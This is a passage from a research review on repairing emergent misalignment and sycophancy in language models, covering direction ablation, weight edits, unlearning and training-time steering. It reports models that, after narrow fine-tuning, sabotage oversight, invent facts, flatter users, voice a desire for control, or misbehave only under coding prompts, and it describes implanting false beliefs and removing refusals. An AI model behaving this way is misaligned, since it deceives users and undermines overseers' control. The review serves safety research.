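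They then ablated two of these directions from the copy trained on bad medical advice. Ablating its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28%. Coverage, the share of misalignment removed, was therefore 71% for the copy's own direction and −241% for the insecure-code direction.

The cosine between the code and medical directions is too small to explain so large an increase. It ranged from −0.10 to +0.02 across layers, so ablating the code direction should remove at most 1% of an activation along the medical one. The two directions are also too close to perpendicular to have been cancelling each other much. Perhaps the code direction contains something else that limits the medical copy's misbehaviour.

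The comparison did not include a random direction, so it does not rule out that the medical copy becomes more misaligned when almost anything disturbs its activations at that layer. The misalignment rate also counts only coherent replies, so a change in coherence may have contributed to the increase. The experiment is good evidence that the code direction failed to fix the medical copy, but weaker evidence that insecure-code directions are harmful in general.

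*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) included the missing control in a second experiment, on a copy of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left it at about 22%, and ablating a direction from insecure-code training did not reduce it. The code-derived fix therefore did not cover the medical failure in either model family, but it was shown to worsen that failure in only one.

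*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also concludes that misalignment directions are largely domain-specific, based on low cosine similarity between directions from different domains at every layer.

An unfinished draft on Llama-3.1-8B groups the failures differently. Directions from six misaligned copies fell into three clusters: two medical copies, a financial and a sports copy, and two copies trained on profanity or malicious behaviour. Directions from the third cluster were 57% to 64% effective at making the advice-trained copies more misaligned, while directions from those copies were only 12% to 15% effective at doing the same to the third cluster. These figures come from adding directions, so they do not show how well removing one would work. The clusters also partly match which research group trained each copy.

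The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training dataset. Wang and colleagues found that each dataset activated a different mix of features, with insecure code producing the most distinctive mix. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

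Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts, but did not make it less accurate. Steering towards a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. In further tests, steering towards the toxic persona feature increased how often the model sabotaged oversight and invented facts, but not how often it falsely claimed to have used a tool. If steering away from the feature has the reverse effects, a fix based on it would leave some misbehaviour in place, even though the feature is active in every misaligned copy.

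In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. A borrowed direction that halves the overall rate might therefore eliminate some kinds of misbehaviour and leave others unchanged.

### Whether the format of the training data explains the disagreement

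The model copies in Soligo's experiments and in Haseeb and Tahir's were all trained on advice, where a person asks what to do and the model gives a harmful answer in ordinary prose. Insecure code has a very different format, so a fix might transfer only between models trained on similarly formatted datasets.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the format while keeping the content. One of their datasets contains statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it is also enough to cause emergent misalignment. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the model writes one that returns the same sentence about recorder solos. They rewrote the medical advice as code in a similar way, and the insecure code as advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as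 the advice or chat versions of the same content.

The directions from their Qwen2.5-32B copies let us compare the effects of format and content.

| Datasets compared | Content | Format | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Different | Similar | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and medical advice as code | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Different | Different | −0.12 |

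Sharing a format made the directions more similar than sharing content did. The direction for bad medical advice was closer to the one for a taste for bad music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. Content also mattered, since the directions for the two medical datasets had a cosine of 0.46 across formats, compared with −0.12 when both content and format differed. These are only three comparisons in one model.

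These cosines may also exaggerate the similarity of advice datasets. A model's activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations, which is called whitening. This reduced the cosine between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest of the six whitened cosines was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, which have different formats. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

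After whitening, code and medicine were the most similar pair even though their formats differ, while a pair with the same format had almost no similarity left. This is a problem for the format explanation. It does not support broad coverage either, because the code direction still failed to repair the medical copy.

A direction found using code can also affect answers that have nothing to do with code. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes four directions, each found by making Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write a single piece of malicious code. Adding any of them, together with a direction that discouraged refusal, led the model to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often talked about surveillance and suppressing dissent. The four directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another,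 so quite different directions seem able to cause similar behaviour.

The disagreement shrinks if we separate causing misalignment from removing it. Drake and Eberstadt built another direction from the instruction-tuned model, without any misaligned copy. Adding it caused broad misalignment in all three models they tried, but ablating it from the medical copy did not help. Misalignment was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they ablated the copy's own direction in the same run. They draw no firm conclusion from the unsuccessful ablation because it acted at the last layer, but the result does show that a direction can be enough to cause a failure without being a good way to remove it.

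The copies may share a core that can trigger misalignment, while each dataset adds something of its own that can sustain it. This account fits most of these results. Removing the core would help a little in every copy, as with Nadaf's 36%, while removing a copy's own direction would work best on that copy and on others with similar training. The account does not explain why the code direction tripled misalignment in Li's medical copy. That result needs to be replicated with random directions before anyone bases a theory on it.

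Format may also affect when a model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek looked aligned in the standard evaluation however much insecure code the mixture contained. With a system prompt about coding, it gave misaligned answers, and it gave them more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Li and colleagues also found more misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the training data. A direction computed from a code-trained copy's answers to ordinary questions might therefore miss much of that copy's misbehaviour when it works on code.

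The advice datasets share more than a format. Wang and colleagues generated all their advice data in the same way, and they attribute its stronger effect to that process rather than to anything special about code. The harm in bad advice is also usually more obvious than a security flaw in a program. Response length can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the apparently rapid repair of misaligned models largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in length.

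### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Li and colleagues have already made the datasets for a better test. They compared directions from the reformatted copies but did not report ablating one copy's direction in a model trained on another. The three explanations predict different results for this test if the ablated direction comes from the medical-advice copy.

| Copy receiving the medical-advice direction | If format matters most | If content matters most | If there is a shared core |
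|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences, in chat | High coverage | Low coverage | Partial coverage |
| Medical advice, as code | Low coverage | High coverage | Partial coverage |
| Aesthetic preferences, as code | Low coverage | Low coverage | Partial coverage |

The last row matters most for testing the shared core, because similarities in format or content couldn't explain transfer there. Researchers would also need to ablate each copy's own direction, to check that its misalignment can be removed, and several random directions, to check that the effect is specific. Reversing the test by ablating a code-format copy's direction from an advice-format copy would show whether Li's 15.28% was peculiar to insecure code.

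Another useful control is a copy of the model trained in the same way on harmless data. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a direction from insecure-code training separated the two classes of activation with 99.6% accuracy, while a direction found by the same procedure after secure-code training did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the first direction reflected the content of the training data rather than the effects of fine-tuning on code in general.

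The replies in the different datasets should be similar in length, and the test prompts should include coding tasks as well as ordinary questions. Each copy should be trained several times, because results vary between runs. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on insecure code using low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One of their five runs on the instruction-tuned model produced no more misalignment than training on secure code.

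The main practical difficulty is that code-format training produces little misalignment. If a copy misbehaves in 2% of replies, a thousand replies contain about 20 failures, and the effect of a fix that removed half of them would be hard to tell from chance variation. Testing the code-format copies would therefore require many more replies than testing the advice-format ones, or prompts chosen in advance because they bring out the failure more often.

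## Edits to weights and interventions during training

Steering and ablation are temporary, so a lasting fix requires changing the model's weights, either by editing them after training or by intervening during training.

Of the lasting changes made to models, researchers have studied edits to facts the longest. Facts are a useful starting point because logic determines what else an edit should change. If an edit changes a person's birthplace from Lyon to Turin, the model should give their country of birth as Italy but still name the same mother.

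### Editing a fact and its consequences

Locate-and-edit methods rely on evidence that a model retrieves many facts in the feed-forward blocks of a few middle layers. As Baser, Yildiz and colleagues explain in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), the tokens that name a subject produce a pattern of activations that works as a key, and the block's weights convert it into a value that shapes the answer. Suppose *W* is the weight matrix, *k* is the key, and *r* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one *W* now produces. The simplest edit is

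*W*′ = *W* + *r k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

This adds exactly *r* to the output for *k*. For the key *k*₂ of another fact, it adds *r* multiplied by (*k*·*k*₂)/(*k*·*k*), which equals the cosine similarity of the two keys if they have the same length. In that case, a fact whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the edited key receives 80% of the change, whether or not it logically should. A method called ROME uses a refinement of this formula. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts the change so that it has no effect on a stored set of other keys.

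*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for ripple effects, the further changes that an edit requires. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then also name that sibling when asked about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is also Prince. Its answer about his mother should not change. The evaluation included only successful edits, and only questions whose supporting facts the model knew before the edit.

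The edits carried over to a subject's other names in at least 87% of cases, but average accuracy across all the tests was only 38% to 66%. After edits with each of three methods, GPT-2 correctly answered 14% to 39% of the questions that required combining the new fact with another one. The edits also preserved only 34% to 39% of the facts about the same subject that should not have changed. This is plausibly because the key comes mostly from the subject's name, so a person's birthplace and mother have similar keys even though neither fact implies the other.

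Newer methods still have this problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. On average, they correctly updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should not have. The second rate is easier to raise because any wrong answer counts as a disturbance, while only the right new answer counts as an update. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, at 71.2%.

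Edits more often disturbed facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the formula predicts. Closeness also helped the facts that should change, but only up to a point. It is hard for one change to the weights to give two facts different new answers when their keys are nearly the same.

An edit can also change what a model says about a fact without changing how it reasons. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit edits mostly failed to carry over to these tasks. Training on 40,000 varied synthetic documents that treated the claim as true often carried over, and the model would then defend the claim in a debate. This training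 worked less well for claims that contradict basic science.

How far a change spreads depends on the method as well as on how the facts are related. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found the same for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. They tested eight methods for removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using about 353,000 questions on topics at increasing distances from that knowledge. All eight did the most damage near the target and less at greater distances, but some caused steep losses at every distance. Each method's pattern was nearly identical across four model families.

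They also found that accuracy fell much further on the original test questions than on new questions about the same topics. A developer who looked only at the original test would have overestimated how much knowledge the method removed and missed the damage to other topics.

### Predicting which facts will change

The gradient of an answer's probability lists how much that probability would change if each weight increased slightly. A small step along one fact's gradient changes another fact's probability in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, therefore proposed predicting ripple effects with the cosine similarity of the gradients, which they call GradSim:

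GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(answer to *x*), ∇*P*(answer to *y*))

GradSim correlated with how well an edit carried over to facts that should change (up to 0.85), but not significantly with changes to facts that should stay the same. It also doesn't measure whether a change is correct. After an edit to make models say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both.

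Baser and colleagues found a measure that takes less compute than GradSim and better predicts how much an edit changes the model's output on other facts. It is the cosine similarity between two facts' activations at a single middle layer, taken at the last token of the subject's name. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

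That is far better than cosine similarity did at predicting behavioural side effects in Ong and colleagues' experiments, but the two tasks differ. Baser and colleagues predicted only the size of a change, while predicting coverage also requires its sign. They also chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. A developer could use the measure to decide which facts to recheck after an edit, but not to tell whether the edit had improved them.

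### Behaviour has no answer key

If an edit changes a person's birthplace to a city in another country but the model still gives the old country of birth, we know the edit was incomplete because the two answers contradict each other. But a model can correct a user's arithmetic and then call the user brilliant without contradicting itself. So if a fix for false agreement doesn't change how much the model flatters users, we can't tell from that result alone whether the fix is too narrow or the two behaviours are separate.

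Logic also cannot determine which side effects are welcome, so someone has to judge what the model should do in each case and write tests for it.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, show that a behavioural edit can have uneven results. They used a sparse autoencoder and a probe to find the roughly 3% of feed-forward neurons most predictive of sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, then fine-tuned only the weights attached to those neurons on examples of the model resisting users' false beliefs. They compared this with fine-tuning on synthetic data that varies the user's opinion independently of the truth. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

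| Topic of the question | Original model | Selected neurons retrained | Synthetic-data training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91% | 50% | 49% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 49% |

Coverage of the neuron-level fix was about 45% for language research and philosophy and −59% for politics. The synthetic data barely changed sycophancy on politics and reduced it on philosophy by only a tenth. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the neuron-level fix may have made the model indifferent on two topics without teaching it to judge the user's view. The model's score for accepting delusional statements, which seem close to the false beliefs in the training examples, rose slightly, from 2.90 to 3.30.

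A lasting edit can also remove something useful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that when a model gives in to a user's false claim, it is partly updating on new information, as it should, but too strongly. To test this, Shapira and colleagues found a very small set of weights that support this kind of sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues had not used responses to reliable corrections to choose the weights, so this decline is good evidence that sycophancy and accepting such corrections share part of their mechanism.

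This resembles the loss of agreement with true statements that Buchan found when steering, but it is harder to notice. A developer could confirm that the model still agrees with true statements and miss that it has become less likely to change its answer when shown good evidence.

Unlearning a behaviour in one area can cause harm in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two open models to stop refusing requests in one area and measured refusals in six others. Unlearning refusals on general safety prompts also made both models refuse much less often in unrelated areas, such as bias and cybersecurity. Unlearning refusals on cybersecurity prompts had narrower effects, mostly on general safety. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so they did not reveal these effects.

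The areas whose activations overlapped most with the target before unlearning tended to lose the most refusals, although the pattern is rough and based on only two targets. Adding examples of appropriate refusals from the other areas to the training data restored most of those refusals.

### Keeping a failure from forming during training

A developer can intervene while a model is learning instead of repairing it after it has learned to misbehave. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning but not afterward. Anything the weights write along those directions during training is removed before it can affect the output, so learning to write there doesn't lower the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold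 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing a model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. A developer using this method therefore has to train a misaligned model before they can prevent the misalignment, and may have no direction for a failure that nobody has seen.

*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, steers the model *towards* an unwanted character trait during training, along a direction called a persona vector. For example, fitting some harmful data might require a reading of 3 along the "evil" direction. Without steering, training changes the weights to supply all 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains when the steering stops.

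Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B. They computed an "evil" vector from the difference between replies under evil and helpful system prompts, without using any of the harmful datasets. They added this vector while training on each of four datasets. The table shows the share of misaligned replies to general questions and to questions like those in the training data.

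| Training data | General questions: no steering | General questions: steered in training | Similar questions: no steering | Similar questions: steered in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

A single vector prevented an average of 96.6% of the broad misalignment, including in the copy trained on code, and the replies became more coherent. It worked more widely than the borrowed directions in the earlier experiments, where a direction from code-trained models did not repair a model trained on medical advice.

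The effect on the narrow behaviour was much less consistent. If we treat harmful answers to similar questions as the neighbouring failure, coverage was 83% for legal advice, 63% for security advice, 43% for medical advice and less than 1% for code. A model trained on insecure code with this protection would look almost perfectly aligned in general conversation but write about as much insecure code as it would without the protection. *Conditional misalignment* reports a similar risk with the mixed training data described earlier, with system prompts that ask for the bad behaviour during training, and with further training afterwards.

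Each result comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues tested only the "evil" vector. They did not measure whether it would also prevent a model from becoming sycophantic or inventing facts. The steering can interfere with ordinary learning. When they trained a smaller model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector, but stayed at 66% with it and fell to 38% at a higher strength. Mixing in 5% carefully chosen harmless data was simpler and prevented almost as much broad misalignment (94.3%) without impairing learning in this way, though it did not prevent the narrow misbehaviour.

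Drake and Eberstadt found that steering *away* from the trait during training made it worse. They trained models on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, across three training runs at each size. Subtracting random directions did not increase it. The arithmetic above suggests why subtracting the misalignment direction did. If the data requires a reading of 3 and the developer subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5, all of which remains when the subtraction stops.

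The effect of a training-time fix may also depend on how the developer trains the model. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with two methods. They found that 3.4% of its replies were misaligned after low-rank fine-tuning, compared with 0.3% after fine-tuning all its weights. A fix that looks effective with one training method may therefore have little misalignment to prevent with another.

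### Removing a persona subspace before, during and after training

Nadaf tested both prevention and later repair on Qwen2.5-14B, using the reckless-versus-careful subspace described in the previous section. The subspace came from the model before any harmful training, so it could not simply reflect the effects of that training.

Without any intervention, harmful fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's replies misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, none of the model's replies to the 83 groups of test questions were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The random subspace probably carried less of the model's normal activity, so this comparison does not fully rule out that removing any heavily used subspace would help. However, adding the subspace's activity to the original model made as many as 45.4% of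 its replies misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

The fix also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data was meant to teach. A score for how well the model had learned this behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on the drop. This may be good for safety, since the behaviour was itself harmful, but it's unclear what the fix removed. The model may have lost a tendency to misbehave, or the ability to portray a bad character at all. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result and would fall whenever those ratings improved.

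The result also depended on where Nadaf blocked the subspace, not only when. Preventing the weights from updating along it, while leaving the activations alone, had no effect (26.6% misaligned, compared with 26.7%). The weight changes that produce misalignment apparently do not lie along the activation directions in which it shows up. This undermines the natural plan of making a fix permanent by finding a direction in the activations and deleting it from the weights.

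Nadaf tried three edits of this kind on models that were already misaligned, and none worked:

- One tried to separate the general tendency to misbehave from the ability to depict a bad author, and to remove only the tendency. The ability declined more than the tendency did.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. That component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
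- The last cleared the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona's activity back in increasing amounts, and misbehaviour returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit had cleared.

In the last case, the disposition had re-formed almost exactly where it was before, so the edit had at most suppressed it. But all three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, and Nadaf judged them by the model's preference between fixed replies, not by what it wrote. Editing the weights that harmful fine-tuning changes might work better. Nadaf constrained those weights during training, which reduced the preference for misaligned replies more than constraining random weights did, but never edited them afterwards.

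These results all come from one model and one low-rank fine-tuning method. They are good evidence that a subspace can be necessary for a failure to form and still be a poor place to edit later, but they are not good evidence that every weight edit will fail.

### Lasting and run-time fixes on the same problem

Nadaf's experiments provide the most direct comparison of reach. Removing the subspace during training prevented the misalignment completely, while removing it at run time eliminated only 36%. Permanent edits to finished models did no better than run-time removal, so the advantage seems to come from intervening before the failure forms rather than from making the change permanent.

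Temporarily changing a fact through the prompt has sometimes carried over to related questions better than permanently editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt with an instruction to imagine that it was true. Average accuracy on the ripple-effect tests was more than 10 points higher than with ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. This is likely because the model can reason from a statement it has just read, while ROME mainly changes the response to one subject. Slocum and colleagues also found that prompts carried a false claim into related tasks better than weight edits did, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Training on synthetic documents carried the claim about as far, and the claim held up better under challenge.

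Before removing any weights, Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by using prompts that warned against deferring to the user and by steering the open models. The more these measures reduced deference to the user, the more they also reduced acceptance of the same answer from a trustworthy source, with a correlation of 0.87 in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones. Removing weights had the same side effect, which suggests that the trade-off comes from how the models handle new information rather than from any one method of intervening.

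Other comparisons involve too many differences to be informative. Kaczér and colleagues compare the roughly 95% reduction from their best training-time methods with the reduction of about 85% that Wang and colleagues achieved by steering a finished model. But Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o, with different training data and a different direction, so any of these differences could explain the ten-point gap.

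## Predicting coverage before the fix is applied

Every result so far comes from applying a fix and then measuring what else changed. A developer choosing between several fixes would rather know this in advance, without the work of building a cross-effect matrix. Researchers have tested several easier ways to predict an intervention's side effects. They have also found ways to predict how far a failure will spread when a model learns it, but the fix for that failure may not spread in the same way.

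### Why cosine similarity does poorly

The predictor that takes the least work is the cosine similarity between two steering directions, because it requires only the directions. To test it, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosine to side effect on the other pairs, and used it to predict every side effect involving the omitted behaviour. Cosine explained 6% of the variation on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening the directions first raised the figure to more than 20% on both Gemma models but lowered it on Qwen, so a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which version to use.

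Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign for one behaviour's effect on another as for the reverse effect. For some pairs, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty on Gemma-3-4B, the two effects have opposite signs, so any symmetric measure gets one of them wrong.

But these reversals occur in only 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects are significant. A symmetric measure that got one sign right in each of those pairs, and both signs right in all the others, would still be correct 87% to 91% of the time. So cosine must be failing for other reasons as well.

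An approximation used by Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, suggests one. If a fix adds a small amount α of a direction *d* to an activation *h*, then a later quantity φ that depends on *h* changes by about

α ∇φ(*h*)·*d*

The gradient ∇φ(*h*) lists how fast φ rises as each entry of *h* rises. If φ is the model's tendency to flatter, the relevant comparison is between the fix's direction and this gradient. Cosine similarity is instead computed between the fix's direction and the flattery direction, which is an average difference between two sets of examples and may differ considerably from the gradient.

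Some developers compute the cosine between a new direction and the refusal direction as a safety check, and treat a low value as a sign that the fix won't affect refusal. In the data from Ong and colleagues, this cosine had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models). The confidence intervals are wide, but none extends above 0.19, so the check has little value on these models.

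A fairly high cosine does not guarantee an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies directions meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, directions built from different question datasets that all used the same kind of cue had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The directions that did not align with the others all came from very early layers, so a low cosine may reflect the layer more than the behaviours. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats the cosine between two directions and the effect of steering with one of them as separate measurements.

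### A forecaster built from ordinary replies

Ong and colleagues built a predictor that is closer to what the approximation requires. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies from each model and had the judge score every reply for all 67 behaviours. They also recorded activations at the layer where steering would act and at a second layer four or five layers later.

From these data they fitted a probe *r* for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations at the later layer. They also fitted a matrix *W* that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. For a fix with direction *v*ᵢ, the forecast effect on behaviour *j* is

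predicted effect = (*Wv*ᵢ)·*r*ⱼ

The matrix maps the steering direction to the later layer, where the probe measures how much of behaviour *j* the mapped direction contains.

This formula uses the steered behaviour's direction and the affected behaviour's probe, so the forecast can change when the two behaviours swap roles. In an invented example, activations have two entries and *W* is the identity matrix. Behaviour A has direction (1, 0) and probe (1, −1), while behaviour B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and probe (0.5, 1). Steering A raises B by 0.5, but steering B lowers A by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2). The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so using it as the forecast would wrongly predict that steering either behaviour raises the other.

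The forecaster was tested by leaving out each steered behaviour in turn, ranking the other behaviours by predicted effect, and comparing that ranking with the measured one. The table gives the average rank correlation for each method.

| Predictor | Formula | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of written definitions | Text similarity | Definitions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
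| Raw cosine | cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) | Directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Same, after rescaling | Directions, ordinary activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the matrix | cos(*v*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) | Scored ordinary replies | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster | (*Wv*ᵢ)·*r*ⱼ | Scored ordinary replies | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on behaviour *j* | Mean over other fixes | Measured matrix | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
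| Probe on the real change in activations | Δ*h*ᵢ·*r*ⱼ | Running the fix | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar fix | Its measured effects | Measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | From repeat measurement | Two sets of prompts | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The definitions were almost useless for prediction, so a developer cannot tell from behaviours' names which ones will move together. The forecaster did better than cosine on all three models and used less than 2% of the replies needed for a full matrix. It can also make predictions about a failure that nobody has managed to steer, because it needs only a probe for that failure.

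Even so, the forecaster's correlations are far below the limit and far below the best that researchers have achieved for factual edits. It correctly predicted which of two behaviours a fix would increase more 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Copying the measured effects of the most similar fix was the best single method, but it works only if someone has already measured many fixes on the same model. Combining it with the forecaster raised the correlation on Gemma-3-12B slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55.

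The forecaster's scores in the table also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because they cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Over all 67 behaviours, its correlations were 0.22 to 0.30, and on Gemma-3-4B the simple average effect did better. On four core safety behaviours, where a developer would most want a good forecast, the correlations were 0.18 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 for Qwen, though a ranking of only four items is very noisy.

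Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the fix and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, the predictions improved on only one of the three models. When they replaced the probes with readouts fitted to the measured effects of other fixes, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the probes extract. One likely reason is that the probes were trained only on ordinary text, and steering produces different activations. Better readouts would help, but fitting these required the compute-intensive matrix that the forecaster was supposed to replace.

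### How much a behaviour moves and in which direction

The size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour affected, and some behaviours move easily. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, initiative rose by more than a point when Ong and colleagues steered towards clear explanations of policy, and fell by 0.90 when they steered towards minimal answers. A developer can therefore look for the largest side effects by ranking behaviours by how far they moved under previous fixes. Of the top five behaviours in this ranking, 42% to 54% had effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecaster's top five.

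This ranking cannot predict the sign of an effect. In the example, knowing that initiative moves easily doesn't tell the developer whether a new fix will raise or lower it, because that depends on how the fix relates to initiative. The forecaster is more useful for predicting signs. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got 68% to 78% of the signs right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For the effects in that tenth that really were large, it got 90% to 97% of the signs right, but the tenth included only about a fifth of all the large effects.

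Cosine predicted signs about as well as the forecaster, even though cosine is symmetric. Cosine's accuracy was 66% to 75% on the tenth of pairs it ranked highest. On pairs that both methods could score, the forecaster led by one to four percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The evidence is therefore stronger that the forecaster can rank side effects than that it can predict which ones will be welcome.

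None of these methods predicts coverage itself. The forecaster's output has no natural units, so it can indicate that flattery will fall, but not by how much, such as from 40% of replies to 30%. It is probably most useful for deciding which failures to measure first.

The length of the vector *Wv*ᵢ can also help a developer choose between two fixes for the same target. It measures how much of the push reaches the later layer, and it had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with a fix's total side effects. Adjusting for steering strength lowered the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.60, but this probably overcorrects, because Ong and colleagues used weaker steering for the more disruptive directions.

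### Predictions from the fix alone

Some predictors use no information about the neighbouring failure. Duan studied how many other features shifted when he steered with a single sparse autoencoder feature. He tested 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. Before steering, he measured how much other features crowded each feature's direction, how often the feature was active alongside them, and how broadly it affected the model's next word.

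These statistics predicted how widely a feature's effects would spread. On GPT-2-small and Llama, the features he predicted would be clean disturbed fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, when he tested them on new text. But the best predictor was crowding on GPT-2-small and the effect on the next word on Pythia. A developer would have to recalibrate the method for each model, and it would still not show whether the disturbed features were related to flattery.

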